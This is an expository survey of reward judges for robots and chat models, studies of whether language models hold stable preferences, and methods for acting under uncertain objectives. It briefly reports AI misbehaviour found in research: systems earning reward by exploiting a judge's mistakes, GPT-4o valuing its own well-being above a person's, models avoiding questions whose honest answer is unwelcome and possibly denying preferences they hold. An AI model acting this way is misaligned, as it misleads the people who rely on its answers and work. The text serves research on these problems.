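Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, surveyed judges that track how far a robot has got with a task. The designer of such a judge has to choose what evidence it receives, how to state the goal, and what form the output takes. Every option loses something:

| Part | Option | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One image | What happened earlier |
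| Evidence | A history of images | Speed, since the judge has more to process |
| Evidence | A before-and-after pair | The longer course of the task |
| Evidence | Simulator state | Use in ordinary rooms, where no software lists every object's position |
| Goal | Words | Physical detail |
| Goal | A picture or demonstration | Tolerance of a new camera angle, object or layout |
| Goal | A program | Anything its variables don't cover |
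| Output | A score | A fixed meaning, since it may stand for progress, similarity or chance of success |
| Output | A change | How much of the whole task is done |
| Output | A ranking | The size of the differences |
| Output | Reward code | Any part of the goal that the code fails to capture |

A single image often doesn't show how far a task has progressed. For example, a robot reaching for its second plate looks much like one reaching for its first. Comparing pairs of images shows whether the last action helped, but estimating total progress then requires adding up many small changes, along with their errors. If each comparison overstates progress by 2 percentage points, the estimate is 60 points too high after 30 comparisons.

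A goal image can show exactly where a glass should stand, which the instruction "leave the glass" doesn't specify. But the image also includes irrelevant details, such as the daylight and the tablecloth, so a model that judges by comparing images may give the same table a lower score under lamplight. A picture of a cleared table also can't express an instruction like "don't break anything".

### Matching a picture to a sentence

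The simplest method turns the picture and the sentence into lists of numbers with CLIP, a network trained on pictures with captions. The reward is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

reward = (image · text) ÷ (length of image × length of text)

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this reward to train simulated agents from short task descriptions. The agents learned most of the tasks with little adjustment to the wording, and larger versions of CLIP gave much better rewards.

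Much of the similarity between a text and a photograph can come from things that never change. Suppose the text "a cleared table" is represented by (0.8, 0.6), a photograph of a full table by (1, 0) and a photograph of a cleared one by (0.6, 0.8), though real lists contain hundreds of numbers. The photograph of the full table already scores 0.8 because it shows a table, and clearing the table raises the score only to 0.96.

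*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a formula that scores changes instead:

reward = (image now − first image) · (goal text − opposite text)

If "a table covered in dishes" is (1, 0), the full table now scores 0 and the cleared one 0.56. The developer has to write a suitable opposite, and a knocked camera also changes the image. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) summarises another remedy, which uses a plain description of the scene to remove irrelevant directions from the goal's list of numbers. In simulations, this brought the scores closer to the true reward.

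Neither remedy shows which part of an instruction the robot got wrong. Zhang and colleagues think similarity scores capture meaning only roughly and usually need further processing before they can serve as rewards.

### The probability of "true"

Vision-language models can also answer questions about a video, so a developer could ask one what percentage of the task is complete. Many models handle such numbers badly. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, get around this by never asking for a number. They show a model the video so far, state that the robot in it completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. The model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "True":

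reward at time t = ln P("True", given the video up to t and the instruction)

If the probability is 2% after the robot clears one dish and 50% after it clears six, the reward rises from −3.9 to −0.7. The method needs no training.

Chen and colleagues tested whether scores rise over the course of successful recordings. They measured the rank correlation between score and time, which is 1 when every frame scores higher than the one before it. On 497 recordings from their own benchmark, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.94 with their method and 0.32 with an earlier method that asks for percentages. But on another collection of recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when asked for percentages (0.57 against 0.43), perhaps because Google's interface forces every question into a chat format.

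A measure that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect 1 on this test. Chen and colleagues therefore also paired videos with the wrong instructions. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, equivalent to a drop in probability from about 19% to 0.6%, so the score does depend on the task.

One way to draw a progress curve is to rescale the probabilities in each recording so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A failed attempt whose probability rises from 0.1% to 1% then covers the same range as a success that goes from 1% to 90%. The rescaled curve therefore can't show whether the robot succeeded, and it can't be computed until the recording ends.

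The raw scores can still be useful. Chen and colleagues used them to give more weight to the helpful steps in demonstrations before training a robot arm to imitate them. The arm did better on all six tasks than it did with ordinary imitation. For example, it placed a doll in a box in 10 out of 10 trials, up from 7. Each task had ten trials, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

### Training a judge on scored episodes

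A developer can instead train a vision-language model on robot videos with known scores. But most collections contain only successful demonstrations, and a judge trained on those alone could do well by giving every video the highest score.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned videos of robots succeeding at tasks into examples of partial success or failure in two ways. The first was relabelling, in which they kept the video but changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. They also clipped videos, cutting them short without changing the instruction. They used language and vision models to propose the new examples and filter out bad ones. To these they added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people score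 robots' natural successes and failures.

The judge watches a whole episode and scores its final state from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, with a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement unmet |
| 5 | All requirements met |

A robot that clears the table and takes the guest's glass could get a 3 or a 4, depending on whether the judge treats the glass as a minor requirement.

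Lee and colleagues chose this scale after experiments on three simulated tasks. Robots learned more slowly from a judge trained to give only pass or fail than from one trained to score progress, and five levels worked about as well as a continuous scale. They also compared judges at different stages of training, using the same simulations rather than real robots, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the success of the robot trained with it.

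They trained two judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 examples. They then compared 22 models on 2,831 further episodes whose scores people had checked. The table gives the average distance from the correct score for some of them, so lower is better:

| Judge | All episodes | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
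| Qwen3-VL 8B (RoboReward 8B before this training) | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

No model was good everywhere. GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one group of episodes and 1.37 on another.

Removing the artificial failures from the training data raised the 4B judge's overall error from 0.85 to 1.45, and removing only the clipped videos raised it to 1.08. On RoboArena, the error stayed near 0.8 in every version. Lee and colleagues conclude that the artificial examples teach the judge about many more robots and scenes than RoboArena covers. But the test also contains relabelled and clipped videos, so the judge may have partly learned to recognise failures made this way.

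For the real-robot test, an arm practised two tasks that the judge had never seen. The table shows how often the arm succeeded in 20 trials after practising with each source of reward:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

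RoboReward was clearly more useful than Gemini on the first task. On the drawer task, the gap between RoboReward and human scoring was only two trials, which could easily be chance. Two judges and two tasks are also too few to show that the correlation found in simulation holds for real robots.

### Failures that nobody staged

In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt succeeded. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

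Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77, while RoboReward 8B scored 0.62. All five judges built to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. This supports the suspicion that specialised training teaches judges to recognise one way of producing failures, although some of RoboReward's drop may come from reducing a five-level score to yes or no.

The models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. When the outcome depended on physical contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole, no model scored above 0.60. If the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success", and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points.

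Training a judge to score progress during a task requires labels for unfinished work, and the easiest label to get is elapsed time. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took frames from successful videos at 10% intervals, starting at 0%, and used those percentages as progress labels. They trained three copies of one model separately: one to choose the more advanced of two frames, one to estimate progress and one to decide whether the task was complete.

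Training cut the progress judge's average error from 0.38 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is still worse than the 0.27 it would get by always answering 0.5, if the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven labels. Yet rewards from all three judges improved robots' success in simulation, and the progress judge helped most. It also improved imitation learning on four real tasks. An inaccurate judge can evidently help a robot that can already roughly do the task, so improvement in the robot is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

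Clock labels fail when a robot undoes its own work. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots, with labels that fall when a robot loses something it had achieved. Roughly one labelled change in ten was a setback. A program that always answered "progress" would therefore be right about 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol when it compared pairs of frames. It would also miss every setback, so Liang and colleagues report setbacks separately:

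| Judge | Setbacks it caught | Share of its reported setbacks that were real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the frames in sequence | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given pairs of frames | 36% | 33% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 4B, given several cameras | 57% | 22% |
| TOPReward, using Qwen3-VL-8B | 50% | 11% |
| Large Reward Models, comparing frames | 75% | 7% |
| RoboReward 4B | 4% | 21% |

Robo-Dopamine is a judge trained to compare states before and after an action. TOPReward detected half the setbacks, but it also reported a setback in about 43% of the cases where the robot had made progress, so it was little better than chance. RoboReward rarely changed its score because its five levels are too coarse.

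The judges were better at ranking finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol and two others gave their highest final score to the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would pick it less than half the time. RoboReward also worked well as a filter. The top tenth of attempts by its scores contained about twice the usual share of complete successes. TOPReward picked the most complete attempt less often than chance, despite its good results on Chen and colleagues' benchmark. A judge can therefore help a developer discard bad recordings even if it is useless for warning a robot about a mistake in progress.

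General-purpose models noticed dropped objects much more often than objects put in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback, but a wrong placement looks like progress unless the judge checks it against the instruction. The table robot would make a wrong placement if it carefully put the guest's glass in the dishwasher.

None of the judges could report that the footage showed too little to score. When the camera showed nothing of the task, most judges that compare pairs of frames still reported progress. In that case, a judge should give no score, or at least a wide range of scores. Extra cameras helped the judges that process each view separately, but the result could depend on which camera the developer listed first.

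### Mistakes followed by recovery

Setbacks are hard to learn from because few recordings label them. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) released 3,156 recordings of one type of robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. In 263 of them, the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping something, and then recovers. Every recording ends in success, so the collection can't be used to test whether a judge recognises when an attempt can no longer succeed.

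The judge REMORA keeps a memory of earlier images and assigns a probability to each level of progress. Suppose it gives equal probabilities to 30% and 70%, because the robot could be carrying its first plate or its second. REMORA picks whichever of the two is closer to its previous estimate, because their average, 50%, would be wrong in either case.

On 120 test recordings of the bottle task, 25 of them with mistakes, REMORA's estimates were off by 3.3 percentage points on average. Taking the median of the same probabilities gave an error of 6.0 points. SARM, an earlier method trained on the same labels, had an error of 3.5 points and ordered the moments within each recording slightly better. The parcel test included only one recording with a mistake, and there the median did slightly better than REMORA's rule.

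Wang and colleagues constructed the reference used to measure these errors. During a mistake, the reference usually falls as fast as it had been rising, so a four-second fumble lowers it twice as much as a two-second one. A plate that breaks in an instant would barely lower it. The recordings also mark where each mistake starts and ends, so other researchers can replace this rule with one based on how much damage the mistake does.

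### Rubrics for text and software

A judge of written work usually receives the request, the answer and a standard to judge the answer against. For a software agent, the evidence might be the agent's closing message, a log of its actions or the state of the system afterwards. A judge that reads only "Your flight is booked" can't tell whether the booking exists. A program can check for the booking, so the judge can assess what is harder to check with a program, such as whether the flight suits the traveller.

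A rubric divides the standard into items that the judge scores separately. Suppose a language model judges the table robot from a log, with 4 points for clearing all seven dishes, 4 for breaking nothing and 2 for leaving the guest's glass. B (everything cleared except the glass) gets 10, A (the glass taken too) gets 8, C (nothing moved) gets 6 and D (a broken plate) gets 4. These scores rank the outcomes in the same order as the user does, and the developer can see which items the robot lost points on.

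The rubric still has the weaknesses of other hand-written objectives. It scores a gamble between B and D above C once the chance of B passes 33%, but the user required 40%. A robot that clears six of the seven dishes gets 6 points, the same as one that does nothing. The developer could fix this by giving points for each dish, but would first have to notice the problem.

Specialists can write rubrics for work that the developer can't assess. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical answers, 262 doctors wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations. Some criteria add points for useful content and others subtract points for harmful content. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. The total score can serve as the reward in training, but then the system being trained can also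 earn reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

### Constitutions, operators and users

Nobody can write a rubric for every request a chat program might receive. Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022, uses a short list of general principles instead. A language model decides which of two answers fits a principle better, and its choices train a reward model much as people's choices would. This saves a great deal of human labelling, but the judge still has to interpret the principles. For example, it would have to decide whether "Be considerate to guests" means a robot should take a glass that a guest left an hour ago.

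A written standard also has to specify whose instructions take priority. Many people use language models through a product made by another company, often called the operator. The operator may want short answers about its own products, while the user wants a full comparison with a competitor's. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document first released in 2024, ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the operator, which it calls the developer, and then the user's. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models also gives operators more trust than users by default, but it doesn't let operators turn the model against users' basic interests.

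Under a standard like this, a robot's manufacturer could forbid it to carry knives even if the user asks, but couldn't have it hide a broken plate from the user. A judge applying the standard needs to know who gave each instruction as well as what it was. Otherwise, a user could claim the manufacturer's authority by typing that a message comes from the manufacturer. The guest gives no instructions, so a ranking of operator and user can't protect her drink, and the standard needs a separate rule about other people's interests.

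### Agreement and bias

Developers often check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. In an early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with experts on 85% of pairs of answers, excluding ties. Two experts agreed with each other on 81%. Guessing would give 50%, so these figures show less skill than they first suggest, and they are weak evidence of how today's models would do.

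Navasardyan and colleagues name three known biases of text judges, which can favour an answer because of its position in the pair, because of its length, or because it came from the same model as the judge. Position bias is the easiest to test, because the developer can swap the answers and ask again. In the 2023 study, GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. A developer can count a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, but this doesn't correct the other two biases, because swapping the answers doesn't change their length or which model wrote them.

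A developer can test a judge for length bias by padding an answer without adding information and checking whether its score rises. Testing whether a judge favours its own model's answers is harder, because those answers may be better. The developer needs scores from people or from a judge built on a different model for comparison, though two models trained on similar text may share preferences.

An agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are biased. Suppose two judges each agree with experts on 85% of pairs. The first judge's mistakes are random and largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while the second's all favour the longer answer. A chat program trained with the second judge will learn to write more than its users want.

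## Whether language models have stable rankings of their own

When a language model scores other systems' work, it applies a standard that people gave it. A model will also answer if someone asks which of two situations it prefers without giving it a standard. These answers might be noise, or they might follow a ranking that training produced without anyone choosing it. A robot guided by such a ranking would have an objective that neither its user nor its designer wrote. Here, a model "prefers" one option to another if it picks the first more often, whether or not it has feelings about either.

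### Five hundred situations, two at a time

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked most questions ten times and swapped the order of the options. Since 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, they used a program to choose which pairs to ask about, mainly those with close scores and few earlier comparisons.

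They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one question to the next. Each outcome gets a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If a horse has a mean of 1.2 and a kayak has a mean of 0.2, each with a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick the horse 84% of the time. Unlike the Bradley–Terry rule, this formula allows each outcome to have its own variance.

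More capable models had more definite preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately. These models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin toss.

The cycles and the held-out choices are better evidence about whether a model has a stable ranking than the form of the equation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that a language model's one-word choice already has the form of a random-utility model, because the network scores each possible word and the scores set the probabilities. For any single pair of options, some utilities will therefore fit the model's choices, so evidence for a ranking has to come from how consistent the choices are across pairs.

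### Lotteries and exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, to see whether a lottery's utility matched the average utility of its outcomes. The typical gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, including when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be an average over the possible candidates.

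The most widely discussed results are the exchange rates. For each good X, such as lives saved in one country, they fitted a curve to the utility of N units:

U(N of X) = a ln N + b

Setting the curves for two goods equal gives the number of units of one that the model treats as worth one unit of the other. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life as much as roughly ten Christian lives. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

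Large exchange rates can come from mild preferences because the logarithm rises slowly. Suppose a is 0.2 for two countries and b is 0.46 higher for the second. The exchange rate is then e^(0.46 ÷ 0.2), or about ten to one. But if the numbers of lives were equal and the variances were 0.5, the model would pick the second country only 68% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities by training. For each question, they had a language model play six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match the split of the citizens' votes. Its agreement with the majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The test questions used new pairs of outcomes, but each outcome had already appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would judge new kinds of situations.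 In free-form answers, the model chose its own highest-utility option 30.0% of the time after training, down from 36.6%.

### When "no preference" is an answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the earlier study found lives valued unequally because it offered no neutral answer. They had GPT-4o compare every pair of 11 countries on two answer scales. With four options and no neutral one, it favoured some countries over others, as in the earlier study. When they added "No preference" as a fifth option, it chose that for every pair.

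Forced choices also raise the problem of position bias. When GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, it picks "A" whichever option is listed first. In both orders, it picks the money if the sum is $10,000 and the car if the sum is $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Counting such cases as 50–50 made the fitted utilities more accurate across many models.

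This reply doesn't explain the preference between countries. If GPT-4o were indifferent between them, averaging over both orders should have produced ties, but a preference remained. The model may have learned to say that all lives are equal while still favoring some countries, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such preferences when asked directly. Khan and colleagues think instead that the format largely creates the preference. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it covers one model and averages ratings instead of fitting curves. Whichever explanation is right, an agent that has to send one ambulance to one of two places faces a forced choice.

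The two groups also disagree about how much wording matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, different labels for the options, and typing errors. Khan and colleagues gave five models an opinion survey and reversed the order of the answers, or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the results by more than the standard deviation between real countries. Both findings can be true, because Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes include some that should stay far apart under any wording, such as an asteroid strike and a gift of $500,000. The overall correlation can therefore be high even if many close pairs change places.

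### A little more of the same thing

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested this in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) by rewriting 100 of the earlier outcomes, each as a series of seven versions from worst to best. A series about hospitality might run from a host who ignores a guest to one who cooks for her and drives her home. They had the model choose between every version and each of 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. A series passes against a given statement if the model picks each version at least as often as it picks any worse one.

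Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions directly, they identified the better one 97% of the time on average. Higher versions also did better overall, so most of the failures were local reversals in a rising trend.

| Model | Passes, reasoning off | Passes, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
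| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves coherence more than size does. This holds within the GPT-5.4 family, but reasoning made GLM-4.5 less coherent. The test is strict, because even a drop from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. However, a model passes if it gives the same answer for all seven versions. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of series with a reliable upward trend, so some of its passes probably came from not responding to the improvements.

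*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) also varied the strength of outcomes, but in trade-offs that affected the model itself, such as being shut down if it earned the most points in a game. Of 48 combinations of model and outcome type, only 8.3% showed meaningful coherence, and 54.2% showed no detectable structure. A model can evidently rank things such as kayaks and carbon taxes consistently without consistently ranking things that might happen to it.

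### Choosing a task and then doing it

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from what people do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied the distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they endorse with their decisions in detailed scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model deciding whether to divert an imaginary trolley is still only answering a question.

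Researchers had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the chosen one. Models chose the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures, more often than they did for creative tasks of the same length. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. The researchers estimated that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. The models' favourite questions were ones the researchers had written to elicit the kind of text models produce when told to write whatever they like.

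Wang and colleagues reproduced the link between capability and coherence. On Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. The correlation was −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured one answer position. On professional tasks, the correlation without those models was −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the figures for all the models because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. But if always picking "A" indicates indifference, as Mazeika and colleagues argue, some of those cycles come from ties that the model had no way to report.

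Allowing models to abstain also affects how well their stated preferences match their choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let models give neutral answers when stating their preferences, and the remaining answers then matched the models' forced choices in concrete cases much better. When models could also abstain in the concrete cases, they abstained so often that the correlation fell to about zero or below.

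### Preferred outcomes as a reason to work harder

A person who badly wants a prize usually tries harder to win it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They first fitted utilities over religions, animal species, countries and policies for seven models newer than those in the original study. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, which reproduced the earlier finding that models' forced choices are consistent.

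The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Judges who couldn't see the promise compared the results:

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
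| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and the others show that the judges could detect differences in quality. Models also did no better work when offered a preferred outcome than when offered none. One weakness is that many of the less preferred outcomes were still good, such as saving lives in a country the model ranked low. A person who ranked those lives lower might work just as hard to save them. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional, though harmful outcomes changed their work under the same framing.

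Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers and used the estimates to predict moves in the final round of economic games, where nobody has to plan ahead. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would keep for itself.

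### A direction inside the network

Consistent answers could come from a quantity inside the network that represents how good an option is. Researchers can look for such a quantity with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, fitted to predict some target. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the utilities they had fitted, and in larger models the probes were nearly as accurate as the utilities themselves. But if a model prefers some topics, a probe can succeed by detecting the topic of a text.

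Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, and trained a probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict each model's utilities. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87.

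Under Gemma's usual character, the probe scored harmful responses 4.52 points below harmless ones. When Gemma was told to play an evil character, the probe scored them 1.15 points above. A similar probe trained on a separate network that represents only the content of a text still scored the harmful responses lower, so content alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

To test whether the probe's direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's weights to Gemma's internal numbers for one task and subtracted them for the other, a method called steering. As they varied the strength and sign, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task went from about 1% to about 99%, while steering along a random direction had no effect. Steering alone doesn't show that a direction represents how good something is, because *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports that steering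 along directions for other concepts also moved one-word choices the intended way in most cases. The evidence for the probe's direction is stronger because it also predicts choices across topics and changes with the character.

It is less clear whether these preferences belong to the network or to the character it is playing. The probe trained on Gemma's usual character also predicted the evil character's choices, though weakly (0.24), and steering along the probe's direction changed the choices of every character tested. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one fixed set of preferences shared by the characters. The network seems to reuse some of its evaluation machinery across characters, while the ranking depends on which one it is playing.

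### Three separate claims

Suppose a language model controls the table robot, and on a questionnaire it ranks leaving the guest's glass above taking it. One claim is that the model will keep this ranking when the question is reworded or the other options change. Experiments support this claim for forced choices between very different outcomes, but less well for small improvements. Whether rankings become more stable as models become more capable is disputed.

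Another claim is that something inside the network produces the ranking. Gilg and colleagues' probe is good evidence of this for choices between tasks, but Gemma is the only model in which they showed that steering can control those choices. Even if the robot's network contains something that produces its rankings, telling the robot to play a ruthlessly efficient butler might reverse its ranking of the glass.

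The last claim is that the ranking guides what the robot does when nobody asks it to choose. Neither of the other claims implies this, because the part of the network that moves the arm may not use the quantity that determines the questionnaire answers. Models do carry out the tasks they pick, but Zhou and Ackerman's results show that a model can rank something highly without that affecting its work. A more direct test would be to tell the robot to clear a table with a half-full glass on it, without mentioning the glass.

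## Acting when the objective is only partly known

A user who tells a robot to "clear the table" may not want it to take a half-full glass. Suppose the robot assigns an 80% probability to the guest having finished with the glass, in which case clearing it is worth 10. It assigns the other 20% to the guest coming back. The glass holds the last of a rare whisky, so clearing it would then be worth −60. Leaving the glass is worth 0 either way. The robot can also ask, which lowers the value of the outcome by 1 because it interrupts the user.

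| What the robot does | Finished with (80%) | Guest coming back (20%) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the glass | 10 | −60 | −4 |
| Leaves the glass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then does as the user says | 9 | −1 | 7 |

A robot that acts on the most likely objective clears the glass, which is the worst of the three options. Asking is best when the robot's confidence that the guest has finished with the glass is between 10% and 98.3%. The calculation is the same if the robot is unsure what the user cares about, rather than whether the guest is coming back.

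Now suppose the robot can't ask and won't learn anything more. If the rival objectives are R₁, R₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

p₁ × E[R₁] + p₂ × E[R₂] + … = E[p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + …]

The right-hand side is the expected value of a single reward function, the average of the rival ones. A robot with a fixed reward of −4 for clearing the glass would therefore behave exactly like the unsure robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves this for a robot that has finished learning from a person and now works alone. Uncertainty about the objective changes what an agent does only if the agent can still gather information, or is risk-averse and gives bad possibilities extra weight.

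### Putting rivals on one scale

An average depends on the size of the numbers in each objective. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents, so "the guest is coming back" would rank the options in the same order with −6 instead of −60. But clearing the glass would then average 8 − 1.2 = 6.8, and a robot that couldn't ask would clear it.

To put the rival objectives on a common scale, the designer needs something that has the same value under all of them, such as an interruption could have here. If an interruption counts as −1 for the user under both objectives, −60 means that losing the whisky is as bad as sixty interruptions, and the user can say whether that sounds right. The designer can usually find such a unit when the rival objectives are guesses about what one person wants. But if one objective is the user's and the other is the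 guest's, someone has to decide how much each person counts.

A designer could avoid this decision by rescaling every objective so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. But this would give a slightly tidier table the same weight as the guest's whisky. Clearing the glass would then average 0.8 and leaving it 0.2, so the robot would clear it.

### A written reward as evidence

One source of rival objectives is the formula the designer wrote. Suppose the designer tested the robot only in rooms without rugs and included no penalty for spilling wine on a rug. A robot that takes the formula literally will treat such spills as harmless. But the designer had no reason to think about rugs, so the missing penalty is not evidence about whether those spills matter.

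Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this reasoning into an inference. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return in those situations)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The average is over the behaviour that the written reward would produce, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w, where w is a list of weights on features of the world:

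P(w is true | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) ÷ Z(w)

Here φ is the list of average feature totals that the written reward produces in the designer's situations, and w·φ is their return under candidate w. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate that scored everything highly would look likely for that reason alone.

Suppose the designer could have written only two rewards, one with a penalty for spills on rugs and one without. In a test room with a rug, the robot spills wine on it once an evening unless there is a penalty. If each spill lowers the true reward by 50 and β is 0.1, the designer would omit the penalty with a probability of e⁻⁵ ÷ (1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.7%. If spills don't affect the true reward, the designer would omit it half the time. The omission multiplies the odds of the second possibility over the first by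 about 75. In a test room without a rug, the designer would be equally likely to omit the penalty in either case, so the robot's beliefs about rugs don't change.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that crossed a grid to reach a target. The designer had dirt and grass in mind and set a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Lava also covered 5% of the squares in the test maps. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square, whose pattern depended on the terrain. A robot that took the written reward literally drove into lava much more often than one that used the method. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward depended on a program that had already sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes mistook lava for target, which misled the literal robot.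 The other robot's inference became harder because it had to find weights on the raw numbers that matched behaviour planned on the sorted squares.

Inference alone wouldn't have kept the robot out of the lava. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average reward is 0, and a robot that maximises the average has no reason to avoid it. The experimenters therefore had the robot draw a sample of candidate rewards and plan for the worst of them. That made it avoid everything unfamiliar, so it would also have avoided good things it hadn't seen before, such as a giant pot of gold.

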